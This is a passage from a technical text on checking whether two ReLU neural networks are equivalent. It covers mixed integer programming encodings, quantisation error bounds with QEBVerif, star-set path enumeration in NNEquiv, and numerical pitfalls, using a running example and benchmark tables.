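The solver begins with the LP relaxation, in which δ can take any value between 0 and 1. With δ = (x + 1)/2, both limits on h equal (x + 1)/2, which is above the true output ReLU(x) everywhere except at x = −1 and x = 1. The output h′ counts negatively, so the LP makes it as small as the constraints allow. Its smallest permitted value is ReLU(x − 0.1), the true output. The relaxed gap is therefore

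(x + 1)/2 − ReLU(x − 0.1),

which is largest at x = 0.1, where it is 0.55. The true gap cannot exceed 0.55, but the solution has δ = 0.55, which is not a phase. The solver therefore splits the problem into two branches:

- With δ = 0, x is at most 0 and h is 0, so the gap is at most 0.
- With δ = 1, x is at least 0 and h equals x. The gap is x − ReLU(x − 0.1), which is at most 0.1 and reaches 0.1 at x = 0.1.

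The maximum of r₁ − t₁ is therefore 0.1. The relaxation gives t₁ − r₁ an upper bound of 0.45, which branching on T's neuron lowers to 0. The largest gap in either direction is 0.1.

On larger problems, the solver keeps splitting branches. It records the best genuine solution found so far and drops every branch whose LP bound is no better than that solution's value. This method is called branch and bound. The true maximum lies between the value of the best solution and the highest bound among the remaining branches. These two numbers still give a valid range if the solver runs out of time, so the 20-second runs for L and U are safe.

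To check a single tolerance ε, the solver can stop once its upper bound is at most ε, which proves equivalence, or once it finds a genuine solution above ε, which refutes it. In the example, the first LP proves equivalence for ε = 0.6, while ε = 0.2 takes one split. Teuber and colleagues also observed longer running times for smaller tolerances on larger networks. In the worst case, the solver has to go through every combination of phases.

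Loose limits weaken the LP bounds. With L = −10 and U = 10 for R's neuron, the first bound in the example would be 5.05 instead of 0.55.

The example needed no split on T's neuron when maximising r₁ − t₁, and Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) generalise this in *SART*. They write ReLU(s) as (s + |s|)/2 and show that, in a maximisation, an absolute value in the objective needs a binary variable only if its coefficient is positive. For r₁ − t₁, neurons in R's last hidden layer therefore need a binary variable only if their weight to the output is positive, and those in T's only if it is negative. The saving doesn't extend to earlier layers, whose absolute values appear in the constraints. On robustness problems for single networks, the shorter encoding reduced running time by up to 34.4%.

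### Encoding the norms

A norm needs absolute values. If a difference d lies between l < 0 and u > 0, a binary variable σ for its sign and four inequalities make a equal to |d|:

a ≥ d,  a ≥ −d,  a ≤ d − 2l(1 − σ),  a ≤ −d + 2uσ.

The two upper limits are needed because the solver maximises a and could otherwise make it arbitrarily large. If the limits on d show that d never changes sign, σ is unnecessary.

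The L1 norm is the sum of these absolute values a₁, …, aₙ. For L∞, further binary variables ρ₁, …, ρₙ select the largest:

D = ρ₁a₁ + … + ρₙaₙ,  ρ₁ + … + ρₙ = 1,  D ≥ aᵢ for every i.

A product such as ρᵢaᵢ is nonlinear, but a new variable can replace it, with inequalities like those for a ReLU forcing that variable to equal 0 when ρᵢ = 0 and aᵢ when ρᵢ = 1. With 10 outputs, L1 adds at most 10 binary variables and L∞ at most 20.

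Interval arithmetic gives loose limits for sums that contain selection variables. If ten absolute values each lie between 0 and 1, it gives their selected sum D an upper limit of 10, although only one term can be non-zero. Kleine Büning and colleagues instead use the fact that the k-th largest of several numbers lies between the k-th largest of their lower limits and the k-th largest of their upper limits. D is the largest of the ten values, so k = 1 and the correct range of 0 to 1 follows.

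### Encoding top-1 and top-k equivalence

For top-k equivalence, the program has to identify R's predicted class and find where T ranks it. Binary variables ρᵢ, exactly one of which is 1, select R's highest output r*:

r* = Σᵢ ρᵢrᵢ,  and r* ≥ rᵢ + μ for every i with ρᵢ = 0.

The small positive number μ forces the highest output to be unique. The same ρᵢ then select T's output for that class, t* = Σᵢ ρᵢtᵢ.

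A table of binary variables πᵢⱼ with k rows finds the k highest outputs of T. Row i selects the i-th highest, no output appears twice, the selected values go from high to low, and no unselected output exceeds the last of them. If t⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th highest output, the violation is

d = t⁽ᵏ⁾ − t*.

It is positive exactly when R's class is not among T's k highest outputs. For k = 1 it is never negative, so a maximum of 0 means the program found no disagreement. With ten classes, the selection takes 20 binary variables for top-1 and 30 for top-2, while sorting all the outputs of both networks would take 200.

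The margin μ keeps ties in R from causing false alarms, but it also makes the program ignore every input where R's two highest outputs are less than μ apart. In the running example with μ = 0.01, the program considers only x ≤ 0.49, where R predicts class 2, and x ≥ 0.51, where R predicts class 1. For x between 0.51 and 0.6, the violation is 0.5 − (x − 0.1) = 0.6 − x, so the solver reports the input 0.51 with a violation of 0.09. With μ = 0.1, the program considers inputs that R assigns to class 1 only from x = 0.6, where T's outputs tie. The maximum violation is then 0 and the pair passes, although the networks disagree for x between 0.5 and 0.6.

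A maximum of 0 therefore proves agreement only where R's margin is at least μ. Setting μ = 0 removes this restriction. The program then checks that every class with the highest output in R also has the highest output in T, so it may reject a pair that differs only at ties.

### Clusters of training data and the maximal radius

To avoid counterexamples that no user would submit, Kleine Büning and colleagues restricted X to regions around clusters of training images. They took their clustering method from earlier work on robustness.

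The method groups the labelled training images into as many clusters as there are labels, then keeps dividing any cluster with mixed labels until every cluster has a single label. Each cluster has a centre c and a radius equal to the average distance of its images from c. The average is more suitable than the largest distance because the outermost images may lie close to a real boundary between two classes.

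The program then requires ‖x − c‖ to be at most the radius. In L∞ this only narrows the range of each pixel. For L1, Kleine Büning and colleagues reuse the encoding of absolute values, which adds one binary variable per pixel. These variables are unnecessary here, because an upper limit on an L1 norm can be written as the linear constraints aⱼ ≥ xⱼ − cⱼ, aⱼ ≥ cⱼ − xⱼ and a₁ + … + aₙ ≤ radius.

Instead of fixing the radius, we can look for the largest radius ϱ around the centre c within which the networks are equivalent. Equivalence requires the networks to agree at every x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ϱ. Maximising ϱ subject to ‖x − c‖ ≤ ϱ and agreement at x does not enforce this, because the constraints only require one such x to exist. The networks agree at c, so x = c satisfies the constraints however large ϱ is, and the problem is unbounded.

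The solution is to search for the nearest counterexample:

minimise ϱ
subject to r = R(x), t = T(x), f(r, t) ≥ v and ‖x − c‖ ≤ ϱ.

A MILP cannot include the strict inequality f(r, t) > 0, so the program uses f(r, t) ≥ v, where the threshold v is a small positive number. In the running example with centre c = 0.8 and v = 0.01, the networks agree at the centre and disagree on top-1 just below x = 0.6. The violation 0.6 − x reaches 0.01 at x = 0.59, so the program returns a radius of 0.8 − 0.59 = 0.21.

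The pair is not equivalent at that radius, but counterexamples with a violation below v may be closer. In this example, the nearest ones are just beyond a distance of 0.2. To certify a slightly smaller radius, we have to fix that radius and run the maximisation program. The results of earlier runs at fixed radii can also be used to bound ϱ.

### Pruned and distilled digit classifiers

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the method on 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 16. The original network had 64 inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLU neurons, and ten outputs. They pruned it in steps of 10%, deleting the smallest weights and retraining after each step. They also distilled it into smaller "student" networks with one to three hidden layers. The input regions were L1 balls around the centres of the five densest clusters, which each contained 66 to 91 training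 images.

For top-1 equivalence, the maximal radius of each cluster stayed roughly constant until half the weights were pruned. At 60% and 70% pruning, it fell for two clusters but stayed level or grew for the other three. At 80% and 90%, it shrank. The paper suggests that about half the weights are enough to represent these clusters, and that a network pruned further concentrates on the digits easiest to classify.

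The radius hardly changes between 10% and 50% pruning, so light pruning preserved no more agreement than heavy pruning. Retraining may explain this, since it changes the remaining weights at every step.

The arrangement of the students' neurons mattered as well as their number. A student with three hidden layers of 12 neurons had the lowest accuracy and, on some clusters, much smaller radii than students with one layer of 36 or two layers of 18, although all three had 36 hidden neurons.

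The top-1 runs took between one and 30 minutes on a laptop with two processor cores. Students were mostly faster to check than pruned networks because they have fewer neurons and so need fewer binary variables. Small radii were faster to check than larger ones because they give tighter limits on each neuron, but the solver also often finished quickly at very large radii, where counterexamples were easy to find. Top-2 equivalence was harder, and within the three-hour limit the solver could only give a lower and an upper bound on the radius.

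The counterexamples can show which of the two networks is wrong. One, within an L1 distance of 13.6 from the centre of a cluster of zeros, still looked like a zero. The original network classified it correctly, but the network with 20% of its weights pruned classified it as a 6. Another, within a distance of 27.2, was also a zero, but the original network classified it as a 5, while the network with 50% of its weights pruned classified it correctly. In that case, it would be better to retrain the original network.

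These distances are small. A total change of 13.6 over all 64 pixels is less than changing a single pixel from 0 to 16, and two people's handwritten zeros usually differ by much more. The certified regions therefore cover slight variations of an average digit, but not the range of images the classifier would receive in use.

Teuber and colleagues later ran MILPEquiv on more networks. It was usually faster than path enumeration on digit classifiers and slower on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. It was also slow to find counterexamples, apparently because the solver took a long time to find any assignment that satisfied all the constraints. In the maximisation program for ε-equivalence, running both networks on any input in X immediately produces such an assignment, so giving the solver one at the start might help.

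### Bounding the error of a quantised network

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) applies mixed integer programming to networks whose weights and neuron outputs both have few bits. With two bits after the binary point, for example, permitted values are 0.25 apart. A hidden neuron rounds its sum to the nearest permitted value, then limits the result to between 0 and some maximum.

The tool checks whether the outputs of the original and quantised networks differ by less than ε everywhere in a region around a given input. Inputs have whole-number coordinates, and the region contains those within a distance r of the given input in every coordinate. The tool compares only the output for the class that the original network predicts at the given input, so a proof doesn't show that the predicted class stays the same.

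QEBVerif first tries to bound the difference without a MILP. Subtracting the two networks' output ranges would be too imprecise, so it tracks the difference layer by layer. If a layer has weights W and inputs x in the original, and W̃ and x̃ in the quantised network, then

W̃x̃ − Wx = W̃(x̃ − x) + (W̃ − W)x.

The first term carries forward the difference from the previous layer, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. The tool also adds the difference in biases and at most half a rounding step. It then works out how the activation functions can change the difference.

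This approach solves the running example without branching. The sums of the two neurons differ by exactly 0.1, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. R's output therefore exceeds T's by between 0 and 0.1.

With rounding, the bounds are usually less exact. For the paper's example network, which has two inputs and two hidden neurons, the layer-by-layer analysis bounds the error between about −0.245 and 0.118 on a region with r = 3. The region contains only 49 inputs, and running both networks on all of them gives errors between about −0.152 and 0.002. The networks therefore meet a tolerance of 0.2 there, but the layer-by-layer analysis can't prove it.

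The tool is complete because it solves a MILP in such cases. The MILP uses the big-M encoding for the original network and additional integer variables for the rounded values in the quantised one. For an output difference e, it requires |e| ≥ ε, and the solver checks whether any solution exists. The encoding writes |e| as 2·max(e, 0) − e, which needs only one binary variable.

The program can also include the bounds on the differences between hidden neurons. These bounds exclude no genuine solution, but they can strengthen the relaxation. In the running example, adding 0 ≤ h − h′ ≤ 0.1 lowers the first LP bound from 0.55 to 0.1, so the solver doesn't need to split.

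Zhang and colleagues tested 2,700 combinations of network, region and tolerance, with 4 to 10 bits and a limit of one hour each. They used collision-avoidance networks and digit classifiers with up to two hidden layers of 512 neurons.

| Method | Share of tasks settled |
|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer analysis alone | 60.19% |
| Followed by a MILP | 85.67% |
| MILP with bounds on hidden differences | 88.59% |

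Because the method is complete, the solver would eventually settle the remaining 308 tasks, but an hour on up to 24 processor threads was not enough.

Enumerating every input is a simpler complete method for the 300 collision-avoidance tasks. These networks have five inputs, and the largest region in this experiment allows 27 values for each, so there are at most 27⁵, or about 14.3 million, combinations. A computer can run two networks of this size on all of them well within the hour. The digit classifiers have 784 inputs with up to seven values each, so enumeration is impossible and the MILP is worthwhile.

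The analysis without a MILP worked best with many bits. On the smallest collision-avoidance regions, its more precise version proved all 25 tasks at 10 bits, 24 at 8 bits, 10 at 6 bits and none at 4 bits. At 4 bits, subtracting the two output ranges proved 15 tasks. Rounding errors are large at that precision and grow from layer to layer in the difference analysis, whereas the quantised network's values stay within a fixed range.

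Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, tried to improve this first stage. They enclose the possible values of each network in a zonotope, a symmetric polytope that is easy to pass through linear layers, and add linear constraints to tighten it. On ten collision-avoidance networks with r = 3, their error ranges had an average width of 1.4, compared with 8.5 for QEBVerif's more precise analysis. At r = 26 their ranges were wider than QEBVerif's, at about 706 compared with 435. Proving a tolerance of 0.4 requires a width of at most 0.8, so the average range from either method was too wide even on the smallest regions. The zonotope method has no MILP stage, so it is incomplete.

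Modelling the rounding also removes part of the mismatch between proofs that assume exact real arithmetic and networks that run in finite precision. QEBVerif models the quantised network's rounding but still treats the original network as computing in exact real arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that verifying a quantised network remains in NP when the constraints on inputs and outputs are linear.

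## Geometric path enumeration through two networks

Geometric path enumeration sends the whole input region through a network layer by layer, one neuron at a time, and splits the region whenever a neuron can be in either phase. Within each part that reaches the output, every neuron has a fixed phase, so the network is linear there. A mixed integer solver instead receives both networks as a single list of constraints, with no record of their layers.

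Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues introduced the method for single networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Bak, Tran and colleagues made it much faster in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020). Teuber and colleagues extended it to two networks in 2021. Their program, NNEquiv, reuses parts of the code by Bak and colleagues.

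### Star sets and zonotopes

The method has to multiply sets of neuron values by weight matrices and cut them in two. It stores each one as a star set, which consists of a centre c, a matrix G and a polytope P:

{c + Gα : α in P}.

The input region X is a star set with c = 0, P = X and the identity matrix as G, so at the start α is simply the input x. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns the point c + Gα into

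W(c + Gα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)α.

The result is a star set with centre Wc + b, matrix WG and the same P. This step is exact and needs only matrix multiplication. Since P stays in the input space, α still represents the original input after any number of layers, and c + Gα gives the values this input produces.

G has one column per input. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so G is a 50 × 5 matrix in every hidden layer. Storing each layer's values as a polytope, by listing its sides, is much less practical, because no efficient method is known for multiplying such a polytope by a general matrix in high dimensions. Tran and colleagues report that star sets were more than 70 times faster than an earlier method that used polytopes stored this way.

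A zonotope is a star set whose P is a box, with separate limits for each entry of α. Finding the largest value of a linear function over a general star set takes an LP. Over a zonotope, a formula is enough. If every αᵢ lies between −1 and 1, the largest value of c + g₁α₁ + … + gₚαₚ is

c + |g₁| + … + |gₚ|,

because each αᵢ can take its best value independently of the others. The disadvantage is that cutting a box along a slanted line does not leave a box, so zonotopes cannot represent the results of most splits.

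### Splitting at an unstable neuron

Tran and colleagues illustrate a split with a layer of two neurons whose sums s₁ and s₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1, so the star set is a square. The first neuron leaves the half with s₁ ≥ 0 unchanged and outputs 0 on the other half, flattening it to a line segment. The second neuron then splits both pieces, producing a smaller square, two segments and a point.

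For a star set, the sum of neuron i is cᵢ + gᵢα, where gᵢ is row i of G. The active case adds the inequality cᵢ + gᵢα ≥ 0 to P. The inactive case adds cᵢ + gᵢα ≤ 0 and then replaces cᵢ and gᵢ with 0. Both cases are exact. In the example, a quarter of the original square maps to the single point. The P of that star set still describes the quarter, so it shows which inputs lead to the point even though their neuron values are identical.

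A stable neuron needs no split. Checking whether a neuron is stable can take two LPs, one to minimise its sum over P and one to maximise it. Bak and colleagues avoid many of these LPs by using a zonotope that keeps c and G but replaces P with a box around it. If the zonotope formula shows that the sum cannot change sign, the neuron is stable. Otherwise, they check the sum at a sample point that they carry along with the set. If the sum is positive there, they only need to find its minimum, which takes one LP.

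Each sequence of phases from input to output is a path. A network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but Bak and colleagues found only 338,600 for one collision-avoidance network on the input region of a standard safety property. Their program checked them all in 88 seconds, while the original implementation, NNV, took three and a half hours. On another property, whose region is the entire input space, their program explored hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation.

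The program also settled more test cases when it followed each path to the output before starting the next. With a limit of ten minutes per case, it settled 120 of 180 this way, compared with about 90 when it advanced all paths together. Most of the gain came from cases where the property was violated, because the program can stop at the first output that violates it.

Star sets are still in use. Ladner and colleagues list NNV among the entrants to the 2026 verification competition, and *NNV3* (2026) extends star sets to networks whose weights can vary as well as their inputs.

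### Running both networks on the same inputs

One way to compare R and T would be to join them into a single network and run the existing algorithm on it. Teuber and colleagues decided against this because the joined weight matrices are considerably larger, and networks of different depths need padding. NNEquiv processes the networks one after the other:

1. It sends the input star set through R. Each path ends in an output star set with centre c_R, matrix G_R and polytope P_R, which is X with all the constraints collected on that path.
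2. It returns to the original input but keeps the constraints, so T starts from the inputs in P_R.
3. It sends this set through T, which may split it further. Each path ends with c_T, G_T and a polytope P_T that lies within P_R.
4. It compares the outputs c_R + G_Rα and c_T + G_Tα for all α in P_T.

Both formulas in the last step take the same α, which is an actual input, so the two outputs always come from the same point. Computing the output sets of R and T separately would lose this pairing, as interval arithmetic does.

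The two networks have to be compared on P_T. R's formula is valid throughout P_R, but T's is valid only on P_T, where T's phases are also fixed.

The splits form a tree, and the parts on which the networks are compared are its leaves. Every split covers the whole set it divides, so the leaves together cover X, and the largest disagreement found across the leaves is the largest disagreement on X. The number of leaves is finite, so the method always ends with the right answer, although coNP-completeness means the number can be exponential.

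In the running example, R(x) = (ReLU(x), 0.5) and T(x) = (ReLU(x − 0.1), 0.5), and NNEquiv starts with the interval [−1, 1]. R's neuron has the sum x, which can have either sign, so the interval splits at 0. On [−1, 0], T's sum ranges from −1.1 to −0.1, so T's neuron is inactive and no further split is necessary. On [0, 1], T's sum ranges from −0.1 to 0.9, which leads to a split at 0.1. The three leaves are:

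| Leaf | R(x) | T(x) | R(x) − T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| [0, 0.1] | (x, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (x, 0) |
| [0.1, 1] | (x, 0.5) | (x − 0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0) |

The leaf [0, 0.1] shows why P_T is the right choice. R's formula for this leaf holds on [0, 1]. If we compared the two formulas on that whole interval, the gap would appear to reach 1 at x = 1, but T's formula for this leaf doesn't hold there because T's neuron is active.

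### Checking a leaf

For ε-equivalence in the L∞ norm, NNEquiv subtracts the two output star sets, which gives

(c_R − c_T) + (G_R − G_T)α,

and finds the largest absolute value of each entry over P_T. This means one maximum per output, with an LP for each sign. In the running example, the maxima for the first output are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second output never differs. The pair therefore passes for every ε above 0.1.

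Top-1 equivalence takes more work. For every pair of different classes i and j, NNEquiv maximises tᵢ − tⱼ over the inputs where j has R's highest output. With n outputs this takes up to n(n − 1) LPs, so the number grows like n². A leaf needs up to 20 LPs for the five outputs of a collision-avoidance network and up to 90 for ten digits. (The program can also hand each leaf to a MILP solver, with the encoding from MILPEquiv.)

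On the leaves [−1, 0] and [0, 0.1], R's first output stays below 0.5, so R can only predict class 2. T's first output is 0.5 below its second there, and both leaves pass. The leaf [0.1, 1] has two cases:

- For x ≤ 0.5, R predicts class 2. The difference t₁ − t₂ = x − 0.6 is at most −0.1, so T agrees.
- For x ≥ 0.5, R predicts class 1. The difference t₂ − t₁ = 0.6 − x reaches 0.1 at x = 0.5, so the check fails.

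R's outputs tie at x = 0.5, so whether this input counts as a counterexample depends on the rule for ties. At x = 0.55, R outputs (0.55, 0.5) and T outputs (0.45, 0.5), so their top classes differ and the input is a counterexample under any such rule.

The failed check also gives all the other counterexamples, which are the inputs on this leaf with x ≥ 0.5 and 0.6 − x > 0, so 0.5 ≤ x < 0.6. Tran and colleagues prove that exact enumeration can collect all inputs that violate a safety property, and the same reasoning works for two networks. An engineer could use the set of counterexamples to measure how much of X the networks disagree on, which is 5% here. NNEquiv stops at the first failing leaf, but Teuber and colleagues suggest extracting such polytopes to sample inputs for retraining.

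### Proving many leaves at once

The exact version of NNEquiv splits at every unstable neuron. It took 54,390 seconds (about 15 hours) on the nine pairs of networks that Teuber and colleagues tested. Much of this work is unnecessary, because a rough description of the two networks' outputs is often enough to show that they are close.

The faster versions first try to avoid splitting. They use an over-approximation that Singh, Gehr and colleagues published in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). If a neuron's sum s lies between L < 0 and U > 0, a parallelogram encloses the graph of the ReLU. The neuron's output h becomes

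h = λs + w + wβ, with λ = U/(U − L) and w = −UL/(2(U − L)),

where β is a new variable between −1 and 1. The slope λ gives the parallelogram with the smallest area. Because β has its own fixed limits, the result is still a zonotope, with one more column in G.

For R's neuron on [−1, 1], L = −1 and U = 1, so h = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25β. For T's neuron, L = −1.1 and U = 0.9, so its output is 0.45x + 0.2025 + 0.2475β′. The difference between them is

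0.05x + 0.0475 + 0.25β − 0.2475β′,

which the zonotope formula places between −0.5 and 0.595. This proves ε-equivalence for ε = 0.6 without any split, but not for ε = 0.2.

When a check fails in this way, the program replaces one over-approximation with an exact split and tries again. Suppose it splits at R's neuron. On [−1, 0], T's neuron is inactive and the gap is 0. On [0, 1], T's sum lies between −0.1 and 0.9, which gives a much narrower parallelogram, and the gap is at most 0.19. One split is therefore enough to prove ε = 0.2. For ε = 0.15, the program also has to split at T's neuron, which gives the three exact leaves.

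This procedure is still complete. The over-approximation contains every real output, so a proof based on it is valid. If the proof fails, the program keeps splitting. In the worst case, it reaches leaves with no over-approximated neurons, where the check is exact.

Over-approximation makes it harder to choose the next split. For example, a later neuron might have the sum ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1) − 0.2. Its true range is −0.2 to −0.1, so the neuron is always inactive and splitting on it would be wasted. But the parallelograms above give a range of −0.7 to 0.395, which makes the neuron look unstable. Teuber and colleagues call such a candidate a ghost split. Splitting at ReLU(x) lowers the upper limit to −0.01, so the neuron no longer looks unstable.

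For one collision-avoidance pair, the over-approximation produced many more split candidates than the exact method, and the program cannot easily identify the ghosts among them. Only the earliest candidate on a path is certain to be genuine, because no over-approximation comes before it. NNEquiv-F, which always splits at that candidate, took 2,489 seconds for the nine pairs, about a twentieth of the exact version's time.

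The new variables also make the LPs larger, because a split at a later neuron produces a constraint that contains them. The next version, NNEquiv-A, removes them from the LP. Consider a later neuron with the sum h − 0.25, where h = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25β is the approximate output of R's neuron. The inactive case requires

0.5x + 0.25β ≤ 0.

The smallest possible value of 0.25β is −0.25, so every solution also satisfies 0.5x ≤ 0.25, or x ≤ 0.5. The LP keeps only this weaker constraint, so it admits some inputs that violate the exact condition, x ≤ 0.25, but excludes none that satisfy it. When the program maximises a quantity that contains β, it adds the largest contribution of β separately. This change lowered the total time to 1,631 seconds.

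### When to stop splitting

Trying a proof after every split can cost more than it saves. If the exact method has p leaves, its tree has 2p − 2 branches, and the program makes p checks. A method that tries a proof at every node may need only q leaves, but it makes almost 2q checks. Let C be the time for a check and D the time to follow one branch to its next split. Even if the over-approximation itself takes no time, trying proofs everywhere is slower when

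p < q · 2(C + D)/(C + 2D).

If C and D are equal, the factor is 4/3, so early proofs must remove at least a quarter of the leaves to be worthwhile. If checks take far longer than branches, early proofs must remove about half. This higher threshold is a concern for top-1 equivalence, where one check can involve 90 LPs.

Ideally, the program would split each path exactly as often as necessary and then make one successful check. Teuber and colleagues tested two rules for guessing the number of splits, or depth, a path needs. NNEquiv-M uses the greatest depth that any earlier path needed, so one difficult path makes the program split too often on all later ones. NNEquiv-L uses the previous path's depth minus one. This suits the tests because neighbouring paths often need similar depths, and subtracting one lets the depth fall again after a difficult stretch.

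To find out how much a better rule could save, they also recorded the required depths in one run and supplied them to another, NNEquiv-O. The total times for the nine pairs were:

| Version | Where it tries a proof | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| NNEquiv-E | at exact leaves only | 54,390 s |
| NNEquiv-F | after every split | 2,489 s |
| NNEquiv-A | after every split, with smaller LPs | 1,631 s |
| NNEquiv-M | at the greatest depth needed so far | 19,191 s |
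| NNEquiv-L | one level above the previous path's depth | 1,553 s |
| NNEquiv-O | at the recorded depth | 635 s |

NNEquiv-O cannot be used in practice because it needs the results of an earlier proof. It shows that choosing the depth perfectly would make NNEquiv-L about 2.4 times faster. The choice of depth therefore matters less than the over-approximation did, unless the rule for choosing it is as poor as the one in NNEquiv-M. Splitting neurons in a different order could produce a smaller tree and save more time, but the experiment did not test this.

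The overall 35-fold speed-up is probably higher than an average user would see. For each pair, Teuber and colleagues chose an input region that was difficult for the exact version, which left the other versions more room for improvement.

### Few inputs favour enumeration

Four of the nine pairs used aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and the other five used classifiers for 8×8-pixel digits. In the collision-avoidance pairs, R was one of two original networks, each paired once with a retrained copy of the same size and once with a smaller student network. Every run used a single thread and had a three-hour limit.

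| Pair | Property | NNEquiv-L | MILPEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance 1, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 167 s | timeout |
| Collision avoidance 1, student | ε = 0.05 | 85 s | timeout |
| Collision avoidance 2, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 327 s | timeout |
| Collision avoidance 2, student | ε = 0.05 | 109 s | 320 s |
| Digits, large | ε = 15 | 36 s | 20 s |
| Digits, small | top-1 | 14 s | 4 s |
| Digits, medium | top-1 | 95 s | 4 s |
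| Digits, large | top-1 | 13 s | 26 s |
| Digits, larger | top-1 | 707 s | 386 s |

NNEquiv was faster on all four collision-avoidance pairs, and MILPEquiv was faster on four of the five digit pairs. Much of this seems to be due to the number of inputs, which is five for the collision-avoidance networks and 64 for the digit classifiers. Teuber and colleagues found that each LP took about ten times as long for the digits, and that the number of constraints did not explain the difference. They suspect the cause is the larger number of variables, since α has one entry for each input. More inputs also allow more linear pieces, and so more leaves.

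The pairs also differed in the property tested, so the comparison does not isolate these effects. All the collision-avoidance pairs were tested for ε-equivalence, while four of the digit pairs were tested for top-1 equivalence, which needs more LPs per leaf. The remaining digit pair was tested for ε-equivalence with a tolerance of 15. By the margin argument, a proof at that tolerance guarantees the same class only where R's highest output exceeds the others by more than 30, so it gives little information about the predictions.

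Like MILPEquiv, NNEquiv takes longer when the tolerance is small. A tight tolerance leaves less room for over-approximation error, as in the running example when ε dropped from 0.6 to 0.15. Teuber and colleagues varied ε from 0.005 to 500 on the collision-avoidance pairs, and MILPEquiv timed out on three of the four when ε was 0.05 or smaller. They suspect that NNEquiv performs better than MILPEquiv at tight tolerances on large networks with few inputs. One possible reason is that NNEquiv can use the order of the layers to choose a split, while MILPEquiv leaves that choice to a general-purpose solver.

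A comparison of counterexample searches was more one-sided, but it is weaker evidence. For each pair of networks, Teuber and colleagues sampled random inputs until they had 100 on which the two disagreed, which gave 900 inputs in total. They then gave both programs a region around each input. With a two-minute limit, NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890 regions and MILPEquiv in 305. Skipping MILPEquiv's slow calculation of bounds for each neuron raised its total only to 315. NNEquiv averaged 2.7 seconds per success, and MILPEquiv averaged 15.

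However, the centre of every region was a counterexample, so running both networks on each centre would have solved all 900 cases almost instantly. The experiment shows that enumeration reaches a concrete input sooner than a MILP solver does, but not that either program finds disagreements that random sampling would miss.

### Nearly identical networks and numerical errors

Nearly identical networks can be difficult for NNEquiv to compare. If T is R with slightly rounded weights, each neuron of T switches phase almost exactly where its counterpart in R does. NNEquiv splits at both places, which leaves a sliver between them, like the leaf [0, 0.1] in the running example. Further splits can increase the number of slivers.

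ReluDiff, by Paulsen and colleagues, bounds the difference between corresponding neurons directly, so it can avoid this work when the weights are close. Teuber and colleagues found that it quickly verified a collision-avoidance network whose weights had changed by about 0.00009 on average after rounding to fewer bits. On the retrained copies, where the average change was about 0.48, it was much slower than NNEquiv for tolerances of 5 or less, and timed out for the smaller of these. It also requires networks with the same structure, while NNEquiv can compare any two ReLU networks with matching inputs and outputs. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues identified NNEquiv's heavy use of LPs and lack of reasoning about weight differences as limitations, and it fell well behind newer tools in their comparison.

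Slivers can also cause wrong answers. LP solvers usually compute with rounded numbers, so they can have trouble distinguishing a very small feasible set from an empty one. Teuber and colleagues report a case in which the solver returned drastically different maxima for the same problem depending on what it had solved before. At other times it declared the problem infeasible.

It is dangerous for the solver to wrongly report a branch as infeasible, because the program then discards the branch without checking it. R and the spiked network R′ from the beginning differ by up to 1 on an interval of width 2 × 10⁻⁹. Two leaves contain the entire spike, and if the solver wrongly declared both empty, the program would certify the pair for any small ε. Treating an empty branch as feasible is less serious, since it only adds work or produces a counterexample that fails when we run the networks on it.

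NNEquiv therefore uses 64-bit numbers by default and discards a branch only after an exact LP solver has confirmed at least once that the branch is infeasible. An exact solver stores every number as a fraction of whole numbers, so it makes no rounding errors. It is slower, but NNEquiv needs it only for branches it is about to discard. Teuber and colleagues say these measures prevent most numerical problems and call for further work on the rest.

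The exact check confirms that a branch is empty, but the maxima at the leaves can still come from the ordinary solver. The matrices c and G also contain small errors from earlier multiplications, so even the exact solver may be solving a slightly wrong problem. Singh and colleagues handle such errors for zonotopes by replacing each coefficient with a small interval, rounding its limits outward and adding an allowance for the order of operations. A similar treatment of NNEquiv would have to include its LPs.

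Even an exact verifier would not match a deployed network that uses floating-point arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that the result of a rounded calculation depends on the order of its steps. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. The same weights can therefore produce different outputs in different software. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that an attacker can systematically exploit these errors. It proposes exact solvers as one remedy, but notes that the solvers' results apply only if the deployed network also computes exactly.

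The effect appears even in the running example. At x = 1, the outputs of R and T differ by exactly 0.1, so x = 1 is a counterexample for ε = 0.1 under the strict definition. In 64-bit arithmetic, 1 − 0.1 gives 0.9, but 1 − 0.9 gives about 0.09999999999999998. A program that tests the counterexample by running both networks therefore finds a gap below 0.1 and rejects the counterexample. At ε = 0.2, the true gap is 0.1 below the tolerance, so rounding errors in networks this small cannot change the result.

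## Networks that are exactly equal although their weights differ

Two networks trained separately almost never compute exactly the same function. Exact equality mostly arises when someone derives one network from another by steps that cannot change its outputs. The derivation is then a proof of equality, which makes searching for a counterexample unnecessary.

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

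Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change the network's outputs, provided each neuron keeps its bias, incoming weights and outgoing weights. We can also multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c. The neuron's sum s becomes cs, and because ReLU(cs) = c·ReLU(s), the division restores its original contribution to the next layer. A negative c does not work because it would make the neuron active where it was inactive, and vice versa.

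The following two networks compute the same function:

N₁(x) = 3 ReLU(2x − 1) + 5 ReLU(4 − x)
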